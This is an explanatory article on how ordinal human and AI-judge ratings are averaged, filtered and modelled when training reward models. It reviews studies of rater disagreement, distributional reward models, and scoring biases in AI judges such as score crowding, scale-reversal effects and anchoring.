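This dependence on the bell curve is central to one defence of ordinary averages. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) argues that assuming a bell curve behind the ratings is just as restrictive as assuming equal steps, and that both assumptions are probably false in most applications. A threshold model estimates the distances between categories from how often people use them. In Syiem and Velloso's illustration, if 10% of ratings are 1s and 15% are 2s, the first two thresholds are −1.28 and −0.67, the points below which 10% and 25% of a bell curve lie. According to the 2020 paper, such distances are no more plausible than equal ones. The paper also objects to simulations that generate data from a threshold model and then show that the threshold model recovers the truth, since one could as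 easily design a simulation that favoured equal steps.

The argument is about factor analysis, which looks for common traits behind answers to many questions, but it also applies to the recipe and the poem. It doesn't show that averages are right. A developer is left with two sets of assumptions and can't choose between them from the ratings alone.

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, suggest checking whether averages can be meaningfully compared before comparing them. In an invented example, 100 Marines and 100 students report how often they feel sad. Forty Marines answer "never" and 30 "always", compared with 5 and 20 students. The students have the higher average, yet more Marines are always sad. Schnuerch and colleagues consider a difference in averages meaningful only if, at every point on the scale, the same group has the larger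 share of answers at or above that point, a condition called stochastic dominance. The comparison between the recipe and the second poem meets this condition. The comparison with the third poem does not, because that poem gets more 5s than the recipe (77% against 69%) but also more 1s and 2s (4% against 0.6%).

Other defenders point to how well ordinary methods perform. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* endorses a review by Geoff Norman, a medical education researcher, who used real and simulated data to argue that standard tests such as the t-test work well on ordinal ratings. In *Exploration of Likert scale in terms of continuous variable*, Huh and Gim (2025) simulated 10,000 datasets for each of many conditions, and compared results from a continuous variable before and after cutting its range into two to seven equal intervals. With five or more categories, differences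 between groups kept over 95% of their standardised size, and less than 10% more data was needed to match the continuous variable's chance of detecting a difference. With two categories, the differences kept about 80% of their size. The false positive rate stayed close to the intended 5%.

This is good evidence that five steps are enough when the categories are equally wide and the variable roughly follows a bell curve. It is weaker evidence about ceilings, because Huh and Gim moved every value beyond the ends of the range to the nearest end before making the comparison, so their continuous variable had the same ceiling as the ratings. The threshold model gives a fuller comparison because the raters' impressions in it have no ceiling. With even thresholds, separating responses of quality 0 and 1, in the middle of the scale, takes about 8% more ratings than it would if raters could report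 their raw impressions. Separating responses of quality 2 and 3, near the top, takes about two and a half times as many as with raw impressions.

Economists have had a similar debate about happiness surveys. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) recounts that Bond and Lang showed in 2019 that virtually any finding from such scales can be reversed by changing the numbers assigned to the categories while keeping their order. *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* replies that a reversal is possible only if people use the scale very unevenly, and that the evidence suggests they use it roughly evenly.

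Kaiser and Lepinteur measured how unevenly people space the points on a rating scale. They asked about 1,100 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to arrange sliders on a line to show how far apart they had considered the categories. On an index where 0 means equal gaps and 1 means a single gap covers the whole scale, the average was 0.17 after adjustments for inattention and low effort. Other methods, including comparing people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, mostly gave similar or lower figures. On a five-point scale, categories worth 1, 2.3, 3, 3.7 and 5 would be about this uneven. In the earlier example of a response rated 4 and 4 and another rated 5 and 2, the first response would still have the higher average with those values, but by 0.05 instead of 0.5.

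They then reanalysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimated effects. About 60% of the effects could change direction if any relabelling that kept the order was allowed, and about 25% could if only plausible amounts of unevenness were allowed. Precisely estimated effects were much less likely to reverse. The relative sizes of effects were more sensitive to relabelling than the directions were, and the estimated trade-off between income and unemployment varied substantially even under plausible relabellings.

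These results support treating ratings as numbers when the question is which of two large groups scores higher and the difference is clear. But a regression reward model also learns how much higher one response scores than another, often from only a few ratings of each. Researchers in other fields also have not settled when ratings can be treated as numbers. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 classifiable tests on ordinal data assumed equal steps between scale points, including 154 that used methods many researchers choose in order to avoid such assumptions.

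## What is lost when raters' scores are averaged?

Averaging narrows the spread of scores even when it does no harm. Suppose each score is the quality of the response plus the rater's own independent error. Across responses, quality has a variance of 0.5 and the errors have a variance of 0.8, so single scores have a variance of 1.3. Averaging over $n$ raters shrinks only the error:

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = 0.5 + \frac{0.8}{n}$$

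With five raters, the variance of the mean score falls to 0.66. A histogram of these means is nearly 30% narrower than a histogram of single scores, which can look like score compression. But the variance due to quality is still 0.5, and two responses that differ by one point in quality still differ by one point in mean score, on average. Averaging reduces only the noise, so the correlation between score and quality rises from 0.62 to 0.87.

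This calculation treats all disagreement between raters as error. Some of the 0.8 may come from careless or strict raters, and some may exist because half the readers want a short answer and half want a long one, but averaging shrinks both in the same way.

### What the mean leaves out

If four raters give one response 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another 1, 1, 5 and 5, both have a mean of 3. A regression reward model can't learn the difference even if the developer keeps every rating, because the squared error for a reward $r$ splits into two parts:

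$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(r - s_i)^2 = (r - \bar{s})^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(s_i - \bar{s})^2$$

The second part, the variance of the ratings, adds 4 to the loss for the contested response whatever the model predicts, so it has no effect on the gradient. If every response has the same number of ratings, training on the individual ratings has the same optimum as training on their means.

A mean score can also reflect how strict the raters were. This doesn't affect comparisons between responses when the same people score all of them, but when different people score different responses, some means are lower only because their raters were stricter. In a study of expert aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s among their scores ranged from 10% to 81%.

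Wang and colleagues report that HelpSteer2's raters rarely scored the same sets of samples. Each rater did score both responses to a prompt, so differences in raters' severity largely cancel when comparing those responses, but not when comparing responses to different prompts.

Some developers then round the mean to a whole number. Three raters on a five-point scale can produce 13 different means, and rounding leaves five. Scores of 4, 4 and 3 average 3.67, and scores of 4, 4 and 5 average 4.33, but both round to 4, which creates a tie. Rounding can also exaggerate a difference, since 3.33 and 3.67 become 3 and 4.

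### The same items under five response patterns

Averages also depend on where raters place their thresholds. In *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, Jack Taylor and colleagues (2022) studied the published ratings that psychologists use to choose words and images for experiments, which usually give a mean and a standard deviation for each item. To see how much thresholds alone could change these statistics, they simulated 100 items with 25 ratings each on a five-point scale.

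The same simulated impressions were converted into ratings under five patterns of thresholds. One pattern had evenly spaced thresholds, while the others favoured the left of the scale, the right, both edges or the centre. An impression of 2.5 became a 3 under the left-biased pattern, a 4 under the even and centre-biased ones, and a 5 under the right-biased and edge-biased ones.

With evenly spaced thresholds, the item means rose almost linearly with the latent values. Under the other four patterns the relationship was curved, so equal differences between items' latent values became unequal differences between their means. The standard deviations also changed, and the same items showed a different relationship between mean and standard deviation under each pattern. The threshold model, fitted with a separate value for each item, recovered the latent values roughly in proportion under all five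 patterns. Taylor and colleagues note that the distortion matters less to someone who only needs the ranking.

Publishing the standard deviation beside the mean is of limited help, because ratings can't go past the ends of the scale and so can understate how much raters' impressions vary. In another simulation, where the spread of impressions differed between items, items with a latent standard deviation of 8 had ratings with a standard deviation of only 1.5 to 2. A version of the model that also estimated each item's spread came much closer to the latent values.

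These simulations are open to the earlier objection that a threshold model will naturally do well on data made with thresholds. Taylor and colleagues partly answer it by replacing the bell curve with other shapes, including flat, lopsided and two-peaked ones. The model still beat raw means, but they tested this only with edge-biased thresholds.

Taylor and colleagues also fitted the model to 81,199 real judgements, on a seven-point scale, of how similar pairs of letters look. The estimated thresholds were unevenly spaced, so a rating of 4 covered 0.55 units of latent similarity while a 6 covered 1.46. The researchers then randomly split the ratings in half 100 times and estimated each pair's similarity from each half. Over most of the scale, the model's estimates agreed better between halves than raw means did. Raw means were more consistent at the bottom, where nearly everyone answered 1,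 but the researchers regard this as an illusion produced by the scale's lower limit.

### Does a middling average mean that raters were split?

*Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables* (Pollock, 2017) examined ratings of how concrete words are, from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete), with about 25 raters per word. Among 14,592 nouns, only a handful had a mean near 3 and a standard deviation even slightly below 1, so raters almost never agreed on a 3.

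Pollock concluded that people mostly judge a word as either concrete or abstract, and that a mean of 3 reflects a split between raters. For example, someone who reads "deed" as a property document may call it concrete, while someone who thinks of a heroic act may call it abstract. He also found that many of the "abstract" words in published memory experiments were really words that raters disagreed about. When he repeated such experiments using words with clearer ratings, the usual memory advantage for concrete words did not appear in the first two experiments but returned in the third, after he added another control.

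Taylor and colleagues describe a reply in which Neath and Surprenant tested Pollock's argument. If averages of split ratings mean little, they should predict memory poorly. Neath and Surprenant found that concreteness affected recall equally whether the words' ratings had high or low standard deviations.

Taylor and colleagues add that ratings can look polarised when the underlying impressions are not. Suppose impressions of a response form a single bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the thresholds between ratings are −0.5, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, which leaves wide categories at both ends. Then 31% of raters give a 1, 31% give a 5 and only 16% give a 3. These ratings have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.64. The mean still follows quality, rising to 3.72 if the centre of the curve moves up to 0.5.

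Ratings collected for reward models can also cluster at the ends of the scale. For *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a language model to ask good research questions, raters scored questions from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding. In the pilot, more than 85% of the scores were 1s or 5s. This could be because the questions were plainly good or plainly bad, because raters disagreed, or because raters used 1 and 5 for a wide range of quality.

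Some disagreements between raters are real, however. When people rated words from 1 for very masculine to 7 for very feminine, "name" and "bridegroom" both averaged close to 4. Raters largely agreed that "name" was neutral, but "bridegroom" divided them, perhaps because it contains "bride". Neath and Surprenant's result is good evidence that a middling average carries information, but it doesn't show that the raters agreed. To check whether they did, a developer needs to compare the spread of the individual ratings with that of other responses with a similar mean.

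### Keeping the raters who agree

Many developers discard data when raters disagree. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected three to five graded comparisons of each pair of responses and coded them from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0. They kept the three judgements closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result.

The researchers dropped a task if its three closest judgements still spanned more than 2 points. For example, judgements of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span 4. This removed 10% of tasks. The researchers also dropped another 22% of samples that came out at zero, as −1, −1 and 1 do, which left 7,118 pairs. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first steps and to 0.878 after they dropped the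 zeros.

These rules leave only pairs in which all the retained raters chose the same winner. No rater could answer 0, so an average can round to zero only if raters chose different winners. Opposing scores within 2 points of each other must be −1 and 1, and the average of any three scores that mix the two rounds to zero.

The selection itself produces part of that unanimity. Suppose two responses are equally good, and each rater tosses a coin to decide which one to call slightly better. With five raters, at least three tosses must match, so the three closest judgements are unanimous and the pair always passes. With four raters it passes 62.5% of the time, and with three, 25%. As with HelpSteer2's ratings, part of the rise in kappa is therefore automatic, and the initial 0.489 better reflects how much people agreed.

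The procedure also favours pairs on which most people would choose the same response. If three raters judge each pair and give only slight preferences, a pair on which 95% of people prefer the same response passes 86% of the time. A pair that divides people 70 to 30 passes 37% of the time, and when it does, its label does not show the disagreement.

Wang and colleagues dropped the zeros because such weak preferences may add noise to training. This is sensible for a reward model meant to learn a shared standard, and their best model led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024 with a score of 94.1. But every item in RewardBench also has a designated winner, so the score doesn't measure how the model handles responses people disagree about.

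### Contested responses and agreed ones

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that much of the disagreement between raters is not error, so averaging it away loses information. They obtained the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2, including those its developers had excluded, and behind MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 response pairs with four raters each. They counted a pair as diverging if raters chose different winners, unless all the judgements were ties or slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, 24% of pairs diverged, and in MultiPref, 39% did.

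To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, listed ten causes of disagreement, and used them to label 50 more pairs from each. A pair could have several causes. Length was the most common, at 44% in HelpSteer2 and 38% in MultiPref. One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Errors in the responses, which some raters may have missed, contributed to the disagreement in 24% and 14% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as style, complexity and ambiguous prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. The samples are small, and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes. Still, better rater training would probably not remove a disagreement about how long an answer should be.

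They then trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter language model and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. On HelpSteer2, a regression reward model trained on aggregated labels gave two responses scores that differed by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed on which was better. When raters strongly preferred opposite responses, the average difference was still 1.34. A language model trained against these rewards would learn one side of a disagreement almost as strongly as a preference that all the raters shared.

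Training on every individual rating did not solve the problem. The average gap fell from 1.57 to 0.68 for agreed winners and from 0.86 to 0.34 for agreed ties. Both gaps shrank by roughly the same proportion, so most of the change was rescaling.

In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model could identify strongly contested pairs. They used AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random uncontested one, so guessing scores 0.5. For models that give each response a single value, they treated a small gap between the two rewards as a sign of dispute, which is unreliable because a small gap can also mean that the responses are equally good. These models scored between 0.40 and 0.49.

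They also built two kinds of distributional reward model, which predict a range of possible scores for each response. The first predicts a mean and a variance, and uses them to calculate the chance that a rater will see a tie, a slight preference or a strong one. It is trained to match those chances to the share of raters who gave each answer. The second predicts the share of raters who will give each score from 1 to 5, and flags a response if both a 1 and a 5 are likely. With perfect predictions, it would distinguish ratings of 1, 1, 5, 5 from ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3.

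| Reward model | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, aggregated labels | 0.683 | 0.482 | 0.663 | 0.458 |
| Regression, aggregated labels | 0.669 | 0.488 | – | – |
| Mean and variance | 0.684 | 0.582 | 0.664 | 0.615 |
| Share of each score | 0.659 | 0.648 | – | – |

The distributional models gained some ability to detect disputes with little or no loss in accuracy, which is how often a model prefers the response that a rater preferred. But the best of them had an AUROC of only 0.648, so when it compares a disputed pair of responses with an undisputed one, it ranks the wrong pair as more contested about 35% of the time.

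Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. The scores of reward models and AI judges correlated much less with the average human rating on the responses that raters disagreed about most. Those responses tend to have averages near the middle of the scale, and any model's correlation with human ratings falls when those ratings cover a narrower range, which may explain part of the drop.

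### Predicting the spread of opinion

A bell curve has only one peak, so a model that predicts a mean and a variance represents ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5 as a wide curve centred on 3. Newer models can represent raters who split into two groups. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) spreads probability over ordered scores and allows several peaks, and *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to match the full distribution of human preferences.

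In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. Their model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score for the response. It repeats this 32 times to produce a range of scores, which they compared with the individual HelpSteer2 ratings. In those ratings, 43% of responses had helpfulness scores at least 2 points apart, and 24% had both low and high scores.

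On helpfulness, the model's predicted distributions were closer to the human ones than those of a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every response. Scores would have to move an average of 0.80 points to turn the model's distribution into the human one, compared with 1.03 points for the baseline. On correctness, the baseline was closer on two of the three measures. The model predicted separate clusters of scores for 63% of the responses with both low and high human ratings, but also for 38% of those whose raters agreed to within a point.

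A language model trained with these rewards scored 74.8 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 for one trained with the better of two ordinary reward models. This result is weak evidence about the value of knowing the spread, because the reward model's standard output for RLHF is the average of its 32 scores. In tests that used the spread directly, Wang, He and colleagues let the reward model skip the 30% of decisions that were most uncertain, and its accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 points on one benchmark. With no decisions skipped, ranking responses by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations added less than half a point.

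Real disagreements between raters may be hard to predict from the text alone. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a moderate correlation between predicted and actual variance, and finds that models often underestimate how opposed raters are on the most divisive items. The paper suggests using such predictions to assign more raters to items likely to divide them.

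A developer who can detect when raters disagree about a response still has to decide what reward to give it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes a neutral reward for training with two AI judges. When the judges' scores for a response are too far apart, the response receives the average reward of the undisputed responses in its group, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

An AI judge can also weigh several people's interests internally and report one score, but the weights it uses are unstable. If a travel plan satisfies one person at 0.9 and another at 0.1, equal weights give 0.50, while weights of 60% and 40% give 0.58. If both people are at 0.5, changing the weights makes no difference. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, had an AI judge assign such weights for reworded versions of the same plans. For plans involving eight people, drifting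 weights moved a score by an average of 14% of the standard deviation among the rewordings. Averaging separate ratings with fixed weights prevents this drift, though someone still has to choose the weights.

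## Do AI judges also crowd their scores together?

AI judges now supply many of the scores used to train reward models. One judge can score a whole dataset, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. Using a single judge removes differences in severity between raters, but it also applies any of that judge's scoring habits to every response.

The most direct evidence of central tendency in AI judges comes from *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had AI judges score drawings from the Clock Drawing Test, in which a person draws a clock showing ten past eleven and a clinician checks it for signs of cognitive impairment. Human raters had already scored each drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers selected 100 drawings for each score from 1 to 5 and all 97 available zeros, 597 in total, so if a judge gave few 0s or 5s,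 it could not be because the sample contained few such drawings.

GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet each received the image and a short description of every score. For comparison, the researchers trained several vision models on other drawings from the same survey. The best vision model missed the human score by 0.52 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.67, and the other judges by 0.75 to 0.87. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of drawings, and the best vision model on 91%.

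GPT-5 does as well as the trained model on that last measure, but the measure counts a one-point error as a success, and GPT-5 made many such errors at the ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings whose true score was 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 whose true score was 5. It scored only 35% of the true zeros and 22% of the true fives correctly. Gemini gave a 5 to just 3 of the 100 true fives. GPT-5 made the same kind of errors on a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

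### Errors at the ends can only point inward

On a scale from 0 to 5, a judge that gets a true 5 wrong can only score it too low, and one that gets a true 0 wrong can only score it too high. These errors therefore don't prove that anything pulls scores towards the middle.

A hypothetical judge with no such pull picks the right score 60% of the time, one point too high 20% of the time and one point too low 20% of the time, but the scale limits its scores to between 0 and 5. A drawing that deserves a 5 therefore gets a 5 in 80% of cases and a 4 in the rest, for an average of 4.8. By the same reasoning, drawings that deserve a 0 average 0.2. A line fitted through the judge's average scores at all six levels has a slope of 0.94, compared with 1 for a judge that makes no errors.

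Errors in the human scores have the same effect. If human raters gave a 5 to some drawings that deserved a 4, even a perfect judge would give the drawings humans rated 5 an average score below 5.

The case for a real pull therefore depends on the comparison with the vision model, which was tested on the same scale against the same human scores. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower than the vision model's, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.096, so its average scores for the zeros and the fives were about a quarter of a point closer together. The difference is small, and GPT-5's larger random errors may explain some of it, since random error alone lowered the slope by 0.06 in the example above.

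The other comparison is weaker than it looks. GPT-5's rate of errors towards the centre was 34.0%, against 25.6% for the vision model. The reported test statistic fits these figures only if they are shares of all 597 drawings, including those scored correctly, so a model that makes more errors of every kind will tend to have a higher rate. The published error averages imply that GPT-5 got roughly 340 drawings wrong and the vision model roughly 250, so about 60% of each model's errors were towards the centre.

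Better evidence comes from how often GPT-5 was right at different points on the scale. The judge in the example is right more often at the ends than in the middle, because half of its errors at the ends would push the score off the scale, so the score stays at the end and is still right. GPT-5 shows the opposite pattern, which random error of equal size along the scale would not produce. It was right on 28% of the zeros and fives combined, while its overall averages imply that it was right on about half of the drawings in between.

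GPT-5's errors also differed between the two ends of the scale. It gave a 0 to 34 of the true zeros and to only 2 of the true ones, so its 0s were a reliable sign of a very poor drawing, though a drawing had to be worse to get a 0 from GPT-5 than from the human raters. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the true fives and to 26 of the true fours, so its 5s did not distinguish the two groups, and stretching its scores outward would not separate them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the 26 show GPT-5 can award a 5, so the shortage of 5s among the best drawings must be a scoring tendency rather than a failure of perception. But a judge that could see the difference and only gave too few 5s would still give more of them to true fives than to true fours.

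### What examples and rewording changed

The vision model was trained on many human scores and had learned where the raters drew the line between a 4 and a 5. GPT-5 had only the phrases "reasonably accurate" and "accurate depiction of the clock task" to tell them apart. Part of the gap may therefore be a disagreement about thresholds, which examples should reduce. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each score.

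They also tested whether medical language made the judge cautious. Developers train language models to avoid harmful answers, so a prompt about cognitive screening might make extreme scores less likely. The researchers replaced the "neuropsychology expert" in the prompt with an "image quality assessment expert" and removed the clinical terms.

| Prompt given to GPT-5 | Average error | Within one point | True zeros correct | True fives correct |
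|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 92% | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 94% | 41% | 52% |
| Without clinical wording | 0.82 | 87% | 37% | 5% |

The examples more than doubled accuracy on the fives, which suggests that many of the errors there came from a lack of information about how the human raters used that score. They helped much less with the zeros. Gemini's and Claude's scores also still shifted toward the middle of the scale when the models received examples.

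Removing the clinical wording made the scores worse, which is evidence against medical caution being the main cause. But the new prompt also told GPT-5 that the clock should show 11:10, which the original prompt hadn't, and this extra requirement may have made a 5 harder to get.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have passed human raters' aversion to extreme scores on to the judges. They did not test this. A test would need to compare the same model's scores before and after preference training. If they are right, models trained on compressed human ratings would produce compressed ratings for the next reward model.

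Douven's explanation for human raters, that an unsure person reports something like the mean of their beliefs, does not easily apply to the AI judges either. The researchers ran the judges at temperature zero, which makes a language model choose its most probable next word or number. A judge whose most probable score was 5 would therefore report 5, not the mean.

The same setting can also crowd scores by turning a slight lean towards one number into a constant score. If a judge gives 4 a probability of 55% and 5 a probability of 45% for each of a hundred responses, it will report a hundred 4s, unless the developer uses the probabilities themselves instead of the top choice.

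### The middle, the top or a few favoured numbers?

The AI judges' clock scores included too few 0s and 5s and too many scores in between, especially 1s and 4s. This pattern is closer to avoiding the ends of the scale than to favoring the middle scores of 2 and 3.

Other judges crowd their scores at different points on the scale. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) compared five judges with human raters on two large sets of chatbot responses, scored from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the responses a 5. GPT-4o tended to give 4s, and Mistral-Small gave 4s more often than the human raters did. None of these three judges tended towards 3, and DeepSeek-V3's pattern is the reverse of GPT-5's with the clocks.

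The patterns were fairly stable for each judge. Li and colleagues tried reversing the list of score descriptions so that it ran from 5 down to 1, shuffling it, and replacing the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. On one of the datasets, reversing the list changed 24% of GPT-4o's individual scores and 46% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Some of those changes could be ordinary variation between runs, which the researchers did not measure separately. But the overall distribution of scores stayed much the same for every judge except Qwen3-8B.

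Including a reference answer in the prompt had a larger effect. When Li and colleagues included one marked with a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give other answers scores close to that mark. A reference answer marked 5 did not pull scores toward 5, and it produced some of the closest agreement with human raters. A developer who adds a single mediocre reference answer to clarify the scale could therefore cause scores to crowd together.

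Scores can also gather at the top even when many of the responses are plainly bad. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Each problem had one solution by an expert and nine by language models, of which mathematically trained reviewers had found four correct and five wrong. Two Qwen judges gave scores close to 10 most of the time, while two GPT-OSS judges spread theirs across the scale. All four received the same prompt and solutions, so the difference came from the judges.

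This crowding removed less information than the histograms suggest. Son and colleagues measured how often a judge scored a correct solution above a wrong one, counting a tie as half. The rate was 69.5% for the larger Qwen judge, whose scores were the most concentrated, and 71.4% for the larger GPT-OSS judge. The gap may be so small because the researchers had each judge score every solution 64 times. If a judge gives one solution a 10 on 60 runs and a 9 on the other four, and another a 10 on 50 runs and a 9 on 14, the averages still differ. A single run would usually give both a 10, which wouldn't help a developer pick the best of several responses.

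Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, provide the broadest survey, with 25 judges scoring the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5. Thirteen judges used all five scores and the other twelve used four. To measure how evenly they used them, the researchers calculated the entropy of each judge's scores:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of outputs with score $k$. A judge that always gives the same score has an entropy of 0, and one that uses five scores equally often has an entropy of 2.32. The median judge's entropy was 1.75, equivalent to using between three and four scores equally often. The lowest was 1.03, equivalent to using about two.

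Most judges use a good part of the scale rather than only one or two scores, but that is little evidence that their scores are right. Expert raters' scores were uneven too, and a judge that answered 4 every time would have matched 34.8% of them. The best of the 25 judges matched 45.2%. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded the request without changing what it asked, a judge's agreement with itself was on average 18 percentage points lower than when they repeated the identical prompt. Most of the scores that changed moved by a single point.

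AI judges therefore generally overuse a few scores, and which ones they favour depends on the judge, the task and the prompt. Scores may crowd just inside the ends of the scale, as in the clock test, or at the top. A developer who assumes central tendency bias and stretches an AI judge's scores away from 3 would make the problem worse for a judge like DeepSeek-V3, whose scores already gather at 5.

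### Reversing the scale

An AI judge may give many 4s because it rates many responses as good, or because it tends to output 4 regardless of what the number means. Reversing the scale can distinguish between these explanations. If 1 now means excellent and 5 means very poor, a response that deserved a 4 should receive a 2. A judge that still gives it a 4 is repeating the number without adjusting for its new meaning.

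Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran this test on seven judges and five benchmarks. They kept the criteria the same, reversed the numbers, and converted the results back. On a five-point scale, a reversed score $s$ becomes $6 - s$. They also repeated the original prompt, because a judge that disagrees with itself on the same prompt will appear to fail the reversal test. The measure of bias is the difference between the two rates of agreement:

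$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

The table shows the results of four of the judges on a benchmark of news summaries.

| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

Gemma reproduced its own scores almost perfectly until the scale was reversed. Without the repeated run, it would look almost as good as GPT-5.4. Reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and in 30 of them by more than two percentage points, the researchers' threshold for a meaningful effect. The largest drop, 33 percentage points, was Gemma's on a ten-point scale.

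Reversed scales are unusual and might make a judge less consistent, so Kim and colleagues ran the reversed prompt twice with GPT-4o-mini on part of the summary data. The two reversed runs agreed with each other 87% of the time, compared with 90% for the two normal runs, but normal and reversed runs agreed only 65% of the time. Reversing the scale therefore changed GPT-4o-mini's verdicts more than it reduced its consistency.

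The results support the idea that judges favor certain numbers regardless of the descriptions attached to them, but they also limit how strong this preference can be. On the summaries, every judge gave the same verdict at least 65% of the time when the scale was reversed, so the descriptions still determined most scores. The measure counts disagreements but doesn't record which way the scores moved, so it cannot confirm that a given judge keeps choosing 4. It also cannot detect a preference for the exact middle, because a 3 on a five-point scale is still a 3 after reversal.

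For six of the seven judges, reversal had the smallest effect on ratings of a summary's consistency with its source and the largest on ratings of its coherence or relevance. A judge can check consistency against the source text but has to rate coherence from a broader impression. Kim and colleagues suggest that numbers matter more when a judge has less to check against, though they note that this doesn't explain all their results. People in the dot-counting experiment likewise relied more on the expected average when they saw the dots less well.

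Kim and colleagues also averaged each judge's normal score with its converted reversed score. If the numbers themselves make a judge's scores $b$ points too high in one direction and, after conversion, $b$ points too low in the other, the errors cancel. The average agreed slightly better with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons. Averaging would not remove a pull towards 3, because that has the same effect in both directions.

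### Earlier scores in the prompt

A judge's scores can also be drawn toward a number that comes from the prompt rather than the scale. When an AI system revises an answer several times, the prompt for each new evaluation may include the previous score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a score in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They had eight judges rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was random and always below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about the text.

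The note lowered the average rating for seven of the eight judges. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. A ceiling cannot fully explain the drop, because the note also lowered ratings by 0.23 points on average where a judge's usual average for a text was between 3 and 4.5, which left room to move in both directions.

On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave a 93% probability to a score beginning with 5. With a note giving an earlier version's failing score, almost all the probability moved to a score beginning with 4, and it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1 or 3.9. Under a simple model of anchoring, each rating would move part of the way towards the earlier score, so a 1 would lower the rating more than a 3.9. On a summarisation task, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's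 rating by about 0.27. The judge may be responding partly to the number and partly to the information that an earlier version failed. The experiment cannot separate the two, because the note always contained an attempt number and a failing score.

The average drop was 0.05 points for code reviews and 0.34 for answers to factual questions, so a code review and a factual answer that would otherwise have received equal ratings could end up about 0.3 points apart. That gap would affect a reward model that learns from differences, whereas a uniform drop would not. The effect on pass rates also varied by judge. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 22 percentage points fewer texts with the note, while Llama-3.2-3B, whose ratings fell by a quarter of a point, passed only 3 points fewer.

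In each of these tests, the prior score was for the same text the judge was scoring. A judge that scores several different responses in one prompt, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, also sees its earlier scores when it writes the next one. Seeing them might make its later scores more similar to the earlier ones, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

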